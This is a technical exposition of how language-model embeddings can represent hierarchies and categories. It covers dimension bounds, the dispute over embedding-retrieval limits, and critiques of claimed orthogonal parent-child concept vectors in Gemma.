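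Allowing small errors greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed. If the readouts for other concepts can be anywhere between −ε and ε, random unit vectors need only on the order of (log n)/ε² dimensions. Alon proved that this is nearly optimal, with a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of order log(1/ε) when ε is between 1/√n and ½.

A simple argument gives part of his result. For any matrix of rank r, the square of the sum of the diagonal entries is at most r times the sum of the squares of all entries. Here the diagonal adds up to n, and the squares add up to at most n + n²ε², so

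r ≥ n/(1 + nε²).

For large n, this is about 1/ε². To get the logarithm, Alon raised every entry to the same power. This shrinks the errors quickly but increases the rank by only a limited amount.

For 82,114 separate concepts and errors of up to 0.1, squaring the entries gives a lower bound of 134 dimensions, while random vectors stay within that error in about 4,500. If the readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, three dimensions are enough, because the concepts can be placed on a circle.

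### The dispute about search engines

Search engines often represent each document and query as a vector and return the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents such a system can return. A similar question arises for language models when the set is a single token, because a model can rank a token first only if some hidden state gives it the highest score.

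The theorem assumes that all query and document vectors have length 1 and that, for every set of k documents out of n, some query vector scores those documents higher than all others by at least 2γ. The query vectors for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, so comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 1/γ)^d sets, where d is the number of dimensions. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the vectors need at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

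A hierarchy has only one set per concept. For 82,114 concepts and the margin of 0.12 from the sum of axes, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 6 dimensions. Random vectors use thousands, so the true minimum remains unclear.

Weller and colleagues also tested how many documents fit when they optimized the vectors directly, without any text. For sets of two, the optimization first failed at 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 120 in 20 dimensions and 626 in 45 dimensions. They fitted a cubic curve to these results and extrapolated to a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions.

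Finally, they built a test called LIMIT. Its documents are short lists of things that a person likes, and its queries have the form "who likes X?". Each of the 1,000 queries has two correct documents, and the queries cover nearly all pairs from a group of 46 documents. The full test places these 46 among 50,000 documents. The table gives the percentage of correct documents found.

| Method | Top 2 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
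|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, one vector with 4,096 dimensions | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per text | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25, keyword matching | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

Promptriever scored highest of the six single-vector models on the top 100. Weller and colleagues' optimized vectors handled 46 documents in 12 dimensions, so these failures don't result from a lack of dimensions. When they trained another model on the test queries, it found 96.5% of the correct documents in the top 2. Training it on similar queries about other things hardly helped.

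Several replies show that the dimension limit is much weaker than the experiments suggest. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed is proportional to k and doesn't depend on the number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for sets of k, so five are enough for pairs. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper used sign rank for its theoretical bound. They have since acknowledged that the sign rank depends only on k, and now use the bound with a margin.

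The margin in 2k + 1 dimensions can be extremely small. For pairs from 46 documents, Bangachev and colleagues' formula guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻⁸. They prove that on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient for the best margin, about 1/(2√k). The required dimension still grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, n.

Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment with optimized vectors and found that the result depends on the training objective. Weller and colleagues had used InfoNCE, which increases the correct documents' share of the total score, much like Nickel and Kiela's objective for WordNet. With a sigmoid objective, which scores each query-document pair separately, close to five dimensions were enough almost regardless of the number of documents, so the cubic curve reflects the training method rather than a limit of the space.

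In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes on 20 search datasets. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched for the best vector for each query. On nearly all datasets, these query vectors could find at least 95% of the correct documents, even with a small 768-dimensional model. But models that computed query vectors from text rarely found more than half. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned model learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries, although all those documents had appeared in training. A model with several vectors per text found 99.8%. The researchers caution that other training methods might do better.

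Learning can also be provably hard. In an artificial search task, a small network could answer every query perfectly, but any learner that uses only averages over the training data, as some forms of gradient descent do, needs exponentially many steps to beat chance. A program that uses individual examples can solve the same task quickly.

Dimension can still be an obstacle for more complicated relations. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs sets of queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while several vectors per text need only polynomial size. "Is a kind of" isn't such a relation as long as each concept has few ancestors. If a language model of Gemma's width fails to represent WordNet's categories as linear readouts, a lack of dimensions is an unlikely reason, and difficulty learning the readouts is more plausible.

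### Dimensions for each requirement

The table lists how many dimensions a tree with n nodes and h levels below the root needs to meet each requirement. The example is a tree of WordNet's size, with n = 82,114 and h = 16.

| What the vectors preserve | Dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tree distances | Impossible if a node has three neighbours | – |
| Exact square roots of tree distances | n − 1 | 82,113 |
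| Tree distances with a distortion of about 3 | Order of log n is enough at fixed depth | 2,048 is enough |
| Order, by comparing each coordinate | At most 2 | 2 |
| Linear readouts with a margin of about 5/n² | 3 | 3 |
| Linear readouts with a margin of order 1/√(h+1) | Order of (h+1)·log n is enough | About 12,000 with random vectors, or 3,100 if the margin can be close to zero |
| Readouts of exactly 1 or 0 | n | 82,114 |
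| Readouts of n separate concepts, with errors up to ε | Order of log n/ε² is enough | Between 134 and 4,500 for ε = 0.1 |

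## Parent and child concepts at right angles in Gemma

Gemma-2B has enough dimensions for readouts of WordNet's categories, but it may not have learned them. In a 2025 paper, Park and colleagues looked for these readouts in Gemma's unembedding vectors and reported that the step from a parent concept's vector to a child's is at right angles to the parent's vector. Critics soon found the same right angles in nonsense categories. Much of the pattern follows from averaging over nested sets of words, although some of the evidence for a learned hierarchy remains.

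### An inner product chosen by meaning

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but training gives no reason to prefer it over the others.

In their earlier paper, Park and colleagues instead choose a rule based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Language and sex are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

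Finding this rule directly would take vectors for a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues therefore assume that separable concepts are statistically independent in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a woman. Under this assumption, one causal inner product of two vectors u and v is

uᵀ · Cov(γ)⁻¹ · v,

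where γ is the unembedding vector of a random token and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. Using this rule is the same as whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary has a variance of 1 in every direction. The final hidden states undergo the compensating map, so the model's predictions stay the same.

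The choice isn't unique, because the requirement leaves one free number per dimension, or 2,048 for Gemma. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1. Other values could change some of the angles. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent two separable concepts, they stay perpendicular when we double the first coordinate, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.6.

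### One value for members and zero for everything else

In the 2025 paper, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to the final hidden state makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. In particular, it must not change how likely "dog" is relative to "cat". Write g(y) for the whitened vector of token y. Adding a vector ℓ to the hidden state multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by

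exp(ℓ·g(dog) − ℓ·g(cat)).

This factor is 1 only if ℓ has the same dot product with both tokens. The same argument applies to any two words that are not animals. The vector ℓ must therefore have one dot product with all animal tokens and another, lower one with all other tokens. Moving the origin of the space makes the lower value zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of ℓ so that the value for members equals its squared length:

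ℓ·g(y) = |ℓ|² if y is an animal, and 0 otherwise.

This gives each concept a vector with a definite length, not just a direction, so that subtracting one concept's vector from another's makes sense.

### The four statements of Theorem 8

Park and colleagues count one concept as below another if all of the first concept's tokens also belong to the second. They state in Theorem 8 that if the concepts have exact vectors of this kind, four sets of right angles follow. In the table, each word stands for its concept's vector.

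| Statement | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) A concept is perpendicular to the step from it to any concept below it | animal ⊥ bird − animal |
| (b) A concept is perpendicular to the difference between two concepts below it | animal ⊥ bird − fish |
| (c) The difference between two separate concepts is perpendicular to the difference between two concepts below one of them | animal − plant ⊥ bird − fish |
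| (d) Successive steps down the hierarchy are perpendicular | animal − organism ⊥ bird − animal |

The proof of (a) adds the step "bird − animal" to a hidden state. The step's dot product with a word's vector is |bird|² − |animal|² for birds, −|animal|² for all other animals and 0 for everything else. Adding the step therefore moves probability between birds and other animals without changing any other distinction. The distinction between birds and other animals applies only among animals, so adding the "animal" vector must not affect it. Under the causal inner product, the "animal" vector is therefore perpendicular to the step.

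The other statements follow quickly. Subtracting (a) for "fish" from (a) for "bird" gives (b). For (c), "plant" must also be perpendicular to "bird − fish", because making plants more likely must not favour one kind of animal over another. For (d), statement (a) and Pythagoras' theorem give

|child|² = |parent|² + |child − parent|².

If we apply this to "organism", "animal" and "bird", the squared lengths of the steps from "organism" to "animal" and from "animal" to "bird" add up to the squared length of the direct step from "organism" to "bird". The first two steps must therefore be perpendicular.

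### Right angles need few dimensions

As in the exact embedding of sentence trees, all the steps along any path down from the root are perpendicular to one another. But here steps on different branches may share axes, which greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed. The following arrangement, which is a new calculation and not a result from the paper, fits the seven-node tree into three dimensions. It satisfies all four statements, with (c) applied to concepts on the same level.

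| Node | Vector | Dot product with "plant" | Dot product with "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| organism | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| plant | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| animal | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| flower | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| tree | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| bird | (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| fish | (1, −1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

Each level has one axis, and the steps from a node to its two children point in opposite directions along it. The step from "plant" to "flower" is the same as the step from "animal" to "bird". A binary tree with h levels below the root therefore needs only h + 1 dimensions. Fewer wouldn't be enough, because the root's vector and the h steps below it on any path are all perpendicular. Nodes with more than two children don't require more dimensions, since their steps can have different lengths along the same axis.

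The requirement that non-members have a dot product of zero takes the most dimensions. In the table, "flower" has a dot product of 3 with itself but 1 with "tree" and with "bird". If each leaf must have a dot product of exactly zero with all the other leaves' tokens, the rank bound from the previous section means that every leaf needs its own dimension. A binary tree with 16 levels needs 17 dimensions for right angles alone, but 65,536 for exact readouts of its 65,536 leaves. Gemma can have exact readouts for at most 2,048 mutually exclusive concepts, so the premise of Theorem 8 can hold only approximately for larger hierarchies.

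The theorem also doesn't require the distances between concepts to match their distances in the hierarchy. In the table, "flower" is as far from "bird" as from "tree". The bounds on the distortion of trees in flat space therefore neither predict these right angles nor rule them out.

### The measurements in Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. For each concept, they collected the tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that name it or something below it in the hierarchy. They estimated the concept's direction by linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the average of the tokens' whitened vectors by the inverse of their covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which the tokens differ widely. Most concepts have far fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions (2,048), so they used a shrinkage estimate of the covariance,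 which pulls it towards equal variance in all directions.

Park and colleagues first tested whether such vectors work for new words. They fitted each vector to 70% of a concept's tokens, then computed its dot products with the other 30% and divided them by its squared length. The theory predicts 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The values were close to 1 for held-out members and close to 0 for random words. When the researchers shuffled the table so that each token received another token's vector, the values for held-out members also fell to about 0. Gemma's vectors for words of the same category therefore share a component that is also present in the vectors of words not used in the fit.

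This test checks the zero for non-members only in an easy case, because few random words belong to a neighbouring category. It therefore provides little evidence about the "bird" vector's dot product with fish tokens. Another of the paper's results suggests that this dot product isn't exactly zero. Vectors of sibling concepts in Gemma have clearly positive cosines, which Park and colleagues expected because siblings share their parent's component. But if the "bird" vector had a dot product of zero with every fish token, it would also have a dot product of zero with any weighted average of those tokens. To the extent that the "fish" vector is such an average, the two sibling vectors would then be perpendicular.

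Next, Park and colleagues calculated how adding the difference between two parent concepts to a hidden state changes the predictions. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities, as the mean and standard deviation over all pairs of words from the two categories.

| Added direction | Change between these two categories | Finer distinction | Change in the finer distinction |
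|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal or reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal or food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete or player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The finer distinctions hardly change on average, but they do change for individual pairs of words. A change of 1.2 multiplies the ratio of two words' probabilities by about 3.3. The test also involves no generated text, because the change depends only on the added vector and the two tokens' vectors. Park and colleagues used vectors fitted to all the tokens, including those on which they measured the change.

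Finally, they tested for right angles. For nearly every noun concept, the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0. The same held for successive steps, for verbs and for the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. It did not hold for Gemma's nouns when the vectors were centred but not whitened.

### The same pattern in nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the published code on two sets of categories that should not form a hierarchy. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness, and the other had five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding table with random vectors. All three tests produced plots similar to those for animals. In their abstract, they call the original results "trivially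 true in high-dimensional spaces".

Golechha and colleagues attribute this to whitening, which makes almost all pairs of tokens nearly perpendicular. After whitening in d dimensions, the average squared dot product over all pairs of tokens is exactly d, and so is the average squared length of a token's vector. If the lengths are similar, a typical cosine is about 1/√d. This is the same as for random vectors, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

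Words in the same category can still have large cosines with each other, because a category of 100 words contains only 4,950 pairs, too few to noticeably change the average over the vocabulary. The results on held-out words show that the words in many categories do share a component. Whitening explains why two arbitrary words are nearly perpendicular, but it does not explain the right angle in statement (a), which is between a parent's vector and a step that starts from it. These two are not independent, and the nesting of the categories explains the angle between them.

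### Averages of nested sets

To show that a made-up hierarchy can satisfy Theorem 8, Golechha and colleagues use six tokens, *a* to *f*, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the other three "rubes". The three kinds of blegg are "lant" (*a*), "nant" (*b*) and "blip" (*c*).

As printed, the example gives "blegg" the vector a + b + c and "lant" the vector a. With these sums, statement (a) fails:

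(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The cosine is −0.82, so the vectors are far from perpendicular. They are perpendicular if each concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors instead of their sum. "Blegg" is then (a + b + c)/3, which has a squared length of 1/3. Its dot product with "lant" is also 1/3, so its dot product with the step from "blegg" to "lant" is 0. The average also meets the condition for an exact concept vector, because its dot product is 1/3 with each blegg and 0 with each rube.

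The corrected argument works for any hierarchy. Suppose all tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and write A for the average over a set of N tokens. The squared length of A is 1/N. If B is the average over any smaller set inside the first, each of B's tokens has a dot product of 1/N with A, so A·B is also 1/N. This gives

A · (B − A) = 1/N − 1/N = 0,

which is statement (a). Subtracting this equation for two different subsets gives (b). Averages over sets with no token in common are perpendicular, which gives (c). For (d), take three nested sets with averages A, B and C, from largest to smallest. Both A and B are perpendicular to C − B, so B − A is too. Nothing in the argument depends on what the tokens mean.

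Even when there are enough dimensions, whitening doesn't make tokens exactly perpendicular, because it also subtracts the average vector. With six tokens, the cosine between every pair is −0.2. This doesn't affect the result, because subtracting the average lowers every dot product between tokens, and every squared length, by the same amount. Each of the four statements involves a difference between two averages, so that amount cancels.

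Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so random vectors satisfy the statements only approximately, with cosines typically within a few hundredths of 0. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation for random vectors in an appendix to the final version of their paper. Nava and Wyart also find near right angles in synthetic vectors based only on how often words occur together.

### What the controls rule out

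Kiho Park, the paper's first author, agreed that the first version had too few baselines, but disputed the example of joy and sadness. The critics had plotted words for joy without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated vectors for both joy and sadness, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness − joy" was 0.68. The two emotions therefore don't satisfy statement (a), which applies only when one concept is below the other. The theory also doesn't predict that opposites have opposite vectors. A vector for "joy" should separate joy words from all other words, not only from words for sadness, and some texts make both joy words and sadness words more likely.

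The final paper added three controls for the right angle in statement (a).

| Token vectors | How the parent and child were chosen | Cosine between parent and step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | True parent, all tokens | Close to 0 |
| Gemma | Random concept as parent | Far below 0 |
| Shuffled | True parent, all tokens | Close to 0 |
| Gemma | True parent, independent 70% samples | Close to 0 |
| Shuffled | True parent, independent 70% samples | About −0.2 |

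The control with random parents shows only that a true parent and child overlap, which their nested sets of tokens already guarantee. If a random parent P is unrelated to the child C, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the step C − P contains −P. The cosine between P and the step is therefore about −0.71 when P and C have the same length. Random vectors would give the same result.

Shuffling the tokens removes all meaning but keeps the nesting, and the right angles remain. Both sides agree on this, and Park wrote in the reply that set inclusion alone yields the right angles. They therefore disagree only about the last two rows of the table.

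Park and colleagues drew 70% of each concept's tokens independently, so a child's sample no longer lay entirely inside its parent's. The right angles remained for Gemma's real vectors but not for shuffled ones. The researchers argue that chance would be very unlikely to produce a cosine of −0.2 in so many dimensions, and that the right angles in the real vectors therefore reflect meaning.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, accounts for the size of the shuffled result. Treat the shuffled tokens as perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let the parent have N tokens, r times as many as the child, and let each sample include a fraction p. On average, the dot product between the two sample averages is 1/N, but the squared length of the parent's average is 1/(pN), which is larger. The step from parent to child therefore points slightly backwards, with a cosine of about

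−(1 − p)/√(r + 1 − 2p).

For p = 0.7, the formula gives −0.24 if the parent has twice as many tokens as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many. Both are close to the reported −0.2. For samples of 100%, it correctly gives 0.

The negative cosine comes from the tokens' individual differences, which don't average out in small samples. In Gemma's real vectors, members of a category share a component large enough to make this effect unimportant. The control thus confirms that different samples of words give similar category averages, as the test on held-out words had already shown.

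### What a shared parent component would add

Even concepts with reproducible averages may not form a hierarchy. Suppose we invent a parent concept by combining 50 words for birds with 50 words for tools. Words of the same kind have a cosine of 0.2 and words of different kinds a cosine of 0, so the two kinds have nothing in common. If we represent each concept by the plain average of its words, the cosine in statement (a) is exactly 0 for both children with all tokens and about −0.03 with independent 70% samples. The invented parent would therefore pass the test that shuffled tokens fail.

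Statement (a) would fail if the children contained different numbers of words. With 10 words for birds and 90 for tools, the parent's average is mostly a tool vector, and the cosine becomes −0.55 for birds and 0.55 for tools. For a large family to satisfy the statement, members of large and small branches must have about the same dot product with the parent. Birds and tools could do this only if their vectors shared a component in the direction of the parent's vector.

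WordNet's categories differ greatly in size, so the cosines near 0 in Gemma probably reflect more than separate clusters of words. But averaging also constrains the cosines. If a parent's tokens divide among its children, the parent's average is the average of the children's, weighted by size. The steps from the parent to the children, weighted in the same way, then add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. This is true in any space, even without whitening, so the spread of the cosines around 0 is more informative than their average. For vectors from linear discriminant analysis, which are not plain averages, the dot products cancel only approximately.

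A union of unrelated real categories of different sizes would be a sharper control than shuffled tokens. It would keep the nesting and the reproducible averages and remove only the relation between the children. If true parents came much closer to right angles than these unions did, that would be direct evidence for a learned parent component.

The similarity between siblings already provides evidence of this kind. With all tokens, the shuffled vectors of a parent and child still have a positive cosine, because the parent's tokens include the child's. Siblings in WordNet usually share few tokens, and their shuffled vectors are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma's real vectors, siblings have clearly positive cosines, which nesting can't explain. The evidence therefore still supports two parts of the original claim. Each category has a shared component that extends to new words, and the similarity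 between neighbouring categories follows WordNet. It is less certain whether the parent's component is equally strong in all its children, as Theorem 8 requires.

### Other networks and mathematical concepts

Similar right angles appear in other networks. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 25 image models and 19 language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They represented each concept by the average of its members' whitened hidden states and took the hierarchy from WordNet. At every layer, the cosine between a parent and the step from it to its child was about 0. The cosine between a parent and its child averaged 0.72, and the cosine between the steps from a parent to two of its children was about −0.30.

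Averaging could also produce much of this pattern. If a parent's vector is the average of its k children's vectors, the steps from parent to child add up to zero. If the steps also have the same length, the average cosine between them is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four children. If the parents' averages in these models include the children's members, neither the right angle nor the negative cosine between siblings is strong evidence of a learned hierarchy.

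Mathematical concepts allow a test that doesn't rely on nested sets of tokens. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) uses structures such as groups and rings, whose definitions determine exactly which are kinds of others. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each structure, and Gangloff computed the structures' vectors from the hidden states of two reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each structure had its own texts, so a parent's vector was not an average over its children's examples.

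With Park and colleagues' estimator, the cosine in statement (a) was between −0.67 and −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. Unrelated vectors of equal length would give −0.71, so the right angles disappeared almost completely when the sets were no longer nested. Unlike the experiment on Gemma, this one also used hidden states instead of unembedding vectors and whole texts instead of single tokens, so it doesn't show that nesting alone caused the right angles in Gemma.

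Gangloff also tested the direction of the hierarchy with simpler vectors. Each structure's vector was the average hidden state for its texts minus the average over all concepts. If Park and colleagues' theory applied to these vectors, texts about a structure would score as high on each of its ancestors as the ancestor's own texts do. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they scored only 42% as high on ancestors three edges away. Scores fell with distance in the hierarchy, but they were no higher for ancestors than for unrelated structures at the same distance. Comparing the scores in both directions gave the expected order in only 54 to 59% of pairs, not clearly better than chance. Word statistics from the texts reproduced the effect of distance equally well.

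The models still contained information about which objects belong to which structures. Gangloff trained a linear readout to tell whether statements of the form "x is a c" were true, and tested it on structures left out of training. The hardest false statements were about objects that belong to a structure's parent but not to the structure itself, such as a statement that a non-abelian group is abelian. Given a true statement and one of these, the readout scored the true one higher about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger. Vectors built from yes-or-no questions about membership, read at the token that names the object, also separated members from non-members well. A network can therefore represent "is a kind of" in a form that the average vector for each concept doesn't capture.

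## Sets of categories as polytopes

The right angles in Gemma concern a parent concept and its children. Park and colleagues also claim that a set of sibling categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a polytope, the convex shape spanned by a finite set of points. Four categories would form a tetrahedron. But almost any four vectors in 2,048 dimensions span a tetrahedron, so the claim has to be more specific before a measurement can contradict it.

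### Equally distant points

A network that keeps k categories at equal distances from one another in Euclidean space needs at least k − 1 dimensions. If one point is at the origin and the common distance is 1, the vectors vᵢ to the other k − 1 points have length 1. Any two of them have a dot product of ½, because |vᵢ − vⱼ|² = 2 − 2vᵢ·vⱼ must also be 1. If Σ cⱼvⱼ = 0, taking the dot product with each vᵢ gives cᵢ = −Σ cⱼ. The coefficients are then all equal to some c with c = −(k − 1)c, so they are all zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent and span k − 1 dimensions. The points form a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron.

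Approximate equality takes far fewer dimensions. If the distances may differ from a common value by a fraction ε, random unit vectors need only on the order of log k/ε² dimensions, and Alon's lower bound for readouts implies that this is nearly optimal. If each of Gemma's 256,128 tokens were assigned a random unit vector, the vectors would be nearly perpendicular and every distance would be within about 9% of √2, whereas exact equality would take 256,127 dimensions.

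Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between token vectors in dozens of open models. In one group, mostly wider models, the mean cosine plus two standard deviations is below 0.1. In the other group, the mean is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all these models use one table for input and output vectors, as Gemma does. Guha concludes that the second group doesn't keep its tokens apart by making their vectors nearly perpendicular. But the tokens could still be almost equally far apart, because adding the same long vector to every unembedding vector raises all the cosines without changing the distances between them or the model's predictions.

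### Neural collapse

Some classifiers do arrange their classes as a regular simplex. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho trained image classifiers on seven standard datasets and kept training them after they had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer, the hidden states of all images in a class converged towards the class average. The averages moved towards the corners of a regular simplex, and the weight vectors of the output layer lined up with them. The researchers named this pattern neural collapse.

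Suppose each of k equally common classes has one unit vector hᵢ, which is both its hidden state and its weight vector. The dot products between different classes are the scores of wrong answers, so training lowers them. Their average can't fall below −1/(k − 1), because |Σ hᵢ|² would then be negative. Each further increase in a wrong score adds more to the training penalty than the last, so the penalty is smallest when all the dot products equal this minimum. The vectors then form a regular simplex around the origin. For four classes, this is a tetrahedron with dot products of −⅓.

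Such a network retains no hierarchy among its classes. A classifier for cats, dogs and trucks would place all three equally far apart, although cats and dogs are both animals. By contrast, a tree's leaves, embedded exactly in flat space, form an irregular simplex with shorter edges between closer relatives.

A regular simplex is impossible when there are more than d + 1 classes in d dimensions, because at most d + 1 vectors can all be at obtuse angles to one another. If we set one vector aside and project the others onto the subspace perpendicular to it, their dot products with one another become more negative. Repeating this d − 1 times leaves one dimension, where at most two vectors can point in opposite directions, so there were at most d + 1 vectors to begin with. With more than 2d classes, some pairs must be at acute angles.

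Gemma has far more tokens than either limit allows. The rank inequality used earlier for readouts implies that the average squared cosine between their vectors can't be noticeably below 1/d, the average for random vectors. So training can't make the vectors closer to perpendicular on average than random ones, but it can affect which pairs are close together.

Language models also lack the other conditions for neural collapse. Some tokens are far more common than others, and a text rarely determines its next token. Many tokens could reasonably follow "I have a", for example, so the model can't move each text's hidden state to the corner for a single token. Neural collapse therefore gives little reason to expect regular simplices in a language model's vocabulary.

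### The polytope claim for Gemma

Park and colleagues define the representation of a categorical concept as the polytope spanned by the vectors that represent its values. This definition makes no prediction, because any finite set of vectors spans a polytope. They point out that it also applies to unnatural sets such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts* (2024) proves a stronger result for "natural" concepts. If the values exclude one another and the model can produce every probability distribution over them, their vectors form a simplex. With three values, this is a triangle. A step towards one corner, at right angles to the opposite side, makes that corner's value more likely without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the other two. If the three vectors lay on a line, no step along it could do this. The first version of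 the paper has this result as a theorem in the main text. The final version has it in an appendix and refers to polytopes in the main text instead.

The condition doesn't exclude the unnatural sets, though. For single tokens, every combination of probability ratios is possible whenever the differences between the unembedding vectors are linearly independent. "Dog", "sandwich" and "running" meet this condition unless their three vectors lie on a line. The condition also can't hold for more than 2,049 tokens at once in Gemma.

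A sharper prediction is that if we project the token vectors onto the space spanned by the differences between the concept vectors, all words for birds should land on one point, all words for fish on another, and all words outside the set at zero. Park and colleagues plotted this projection for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles. They used word lists from GPT-4 that they had checked by hand, because WordNet divides animals into less familiar groups such as chordates. They describe the words as concentrated at the corners of the polytope.

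The theory puts the words at the corners only if the concept vectors are perpendicular. If these vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of c between each pair, the words should lie 1/(1 − c) times as far from the polytope's centre as the corners do. For c = 0.3, that is 43% further out. Since sibling concepts in Gemma have positive cosines, words that fit the theory exactly would not lie at the corners.

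The actual words are also scattered. When Park and colleagues added the step from "plant" to "animal", the change between the two categories averaged 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2 over pairs of words. If both categories are equally scattered, the words in each have a standard deviation of about 0.8 along this direction, or a sixth of the gap between the categories.

### Why random categories look the same

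Golechha and colleagues' nonsense categories and random unembedding vectors also produced similar simplices. One reason is that k points form a simplex unless they fit into fewer than k − 1 dimensions. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions, for example, have zero probability of lying in one plane.

The clusters at the corners instead arise because Park and colleagues fitted the concept vectors to the same words that they plotted. As in the example of bleggs and rubes, each of N random words has a dot product with their average that is close to what the theory predicts for members of a category. The dot product typically differs from the predicted value by √(N/d), or 22% for 100 words in 2,048 dimensions. On a plot, these words would form a cloud around a corner, and the rest of the vocabulary would form a cloud around zero.

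The same calculation gives a chance value for the step from "plant" to "animal". For two random sets of 100 words with vectors of average length, adding the difference between the sets' averages, scaled to length 1, would change the logarithm of the ratio by 6.4, with a standard deviation of 1.4. For sets of 200 words, the change would be 4.5. The measured change of 5.1 is therefore about what random sets of this size would produce.

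### Measurements that could contradict the claim

Concentration at the corners is a real test if the plotted words were left out of the fit. New words from a random set would fall around the centre of the polytope, and with four sets about a quarter of them would be nearest to the right corner, while new words from real categories should do much better. Park and colleagues' test on held-out words hardly involved sibling categories, so it doesn't show whether a new bird word lands nearer to "bird" than to "fish".

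A regular simplex, which has equal edges, would not be evidence of learned categories. Averages of random word sets of the same size are almost equally far apart, so a regular simplex is expected by chance. Random sets of different sizes produce unequal edges, also without learned categories, because the squared distance between two averages is proportional to 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of words in the two sets.

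Researchers could remove this effect by splitting each category's words into two halves and computing every edge once from each half. The dot product of the two versions of an edge estimates its squared length without the contribution of individual words. The estimates would be near zero for random sets, and for real categories they would show which siblings are closer.

### What the output layer requires

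If the output layer has no bias term (a fixed amount added to each token's score), a token can be the model's single top prediction only if its unembedding vector is a corner of the polytope spanned by all the unembedding vectors. Any other vector in the polytope is a weighted average of corners, so its score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Conversely, each corner lies further out in some direction than every other point in the polytope, and a hidden state in that direction makes the corner's token the top prediction.

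For example, suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The first three vectors add up to zero, so their scores do too, and at least one of those scores is zero or more. The fourth token always scores zero, so it can never be the single top prediction.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same condition from the side of the hidden states. The output layer divides their space into cells, one for each token, and a token is the top prediction for every hidden state in its cell. For a hidden state f and an unembedding vector g,

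|f − g/2|² − |g|²/4 = |f|² − f·g,

so the token with the highest score is the one with the smallest value on the left. Each cell therefore has a centre at g/2, but a token with a long vector gets more room than distance alone would give it. Tokens inside the polytope have no cell. The paper defines a concept as one cell and a category as the union of several, and notes that a flat boundary can separate any two concepts. This is also true of random vectors, because each cell is an intersection of regions with flat boundaries and is therefore convex.

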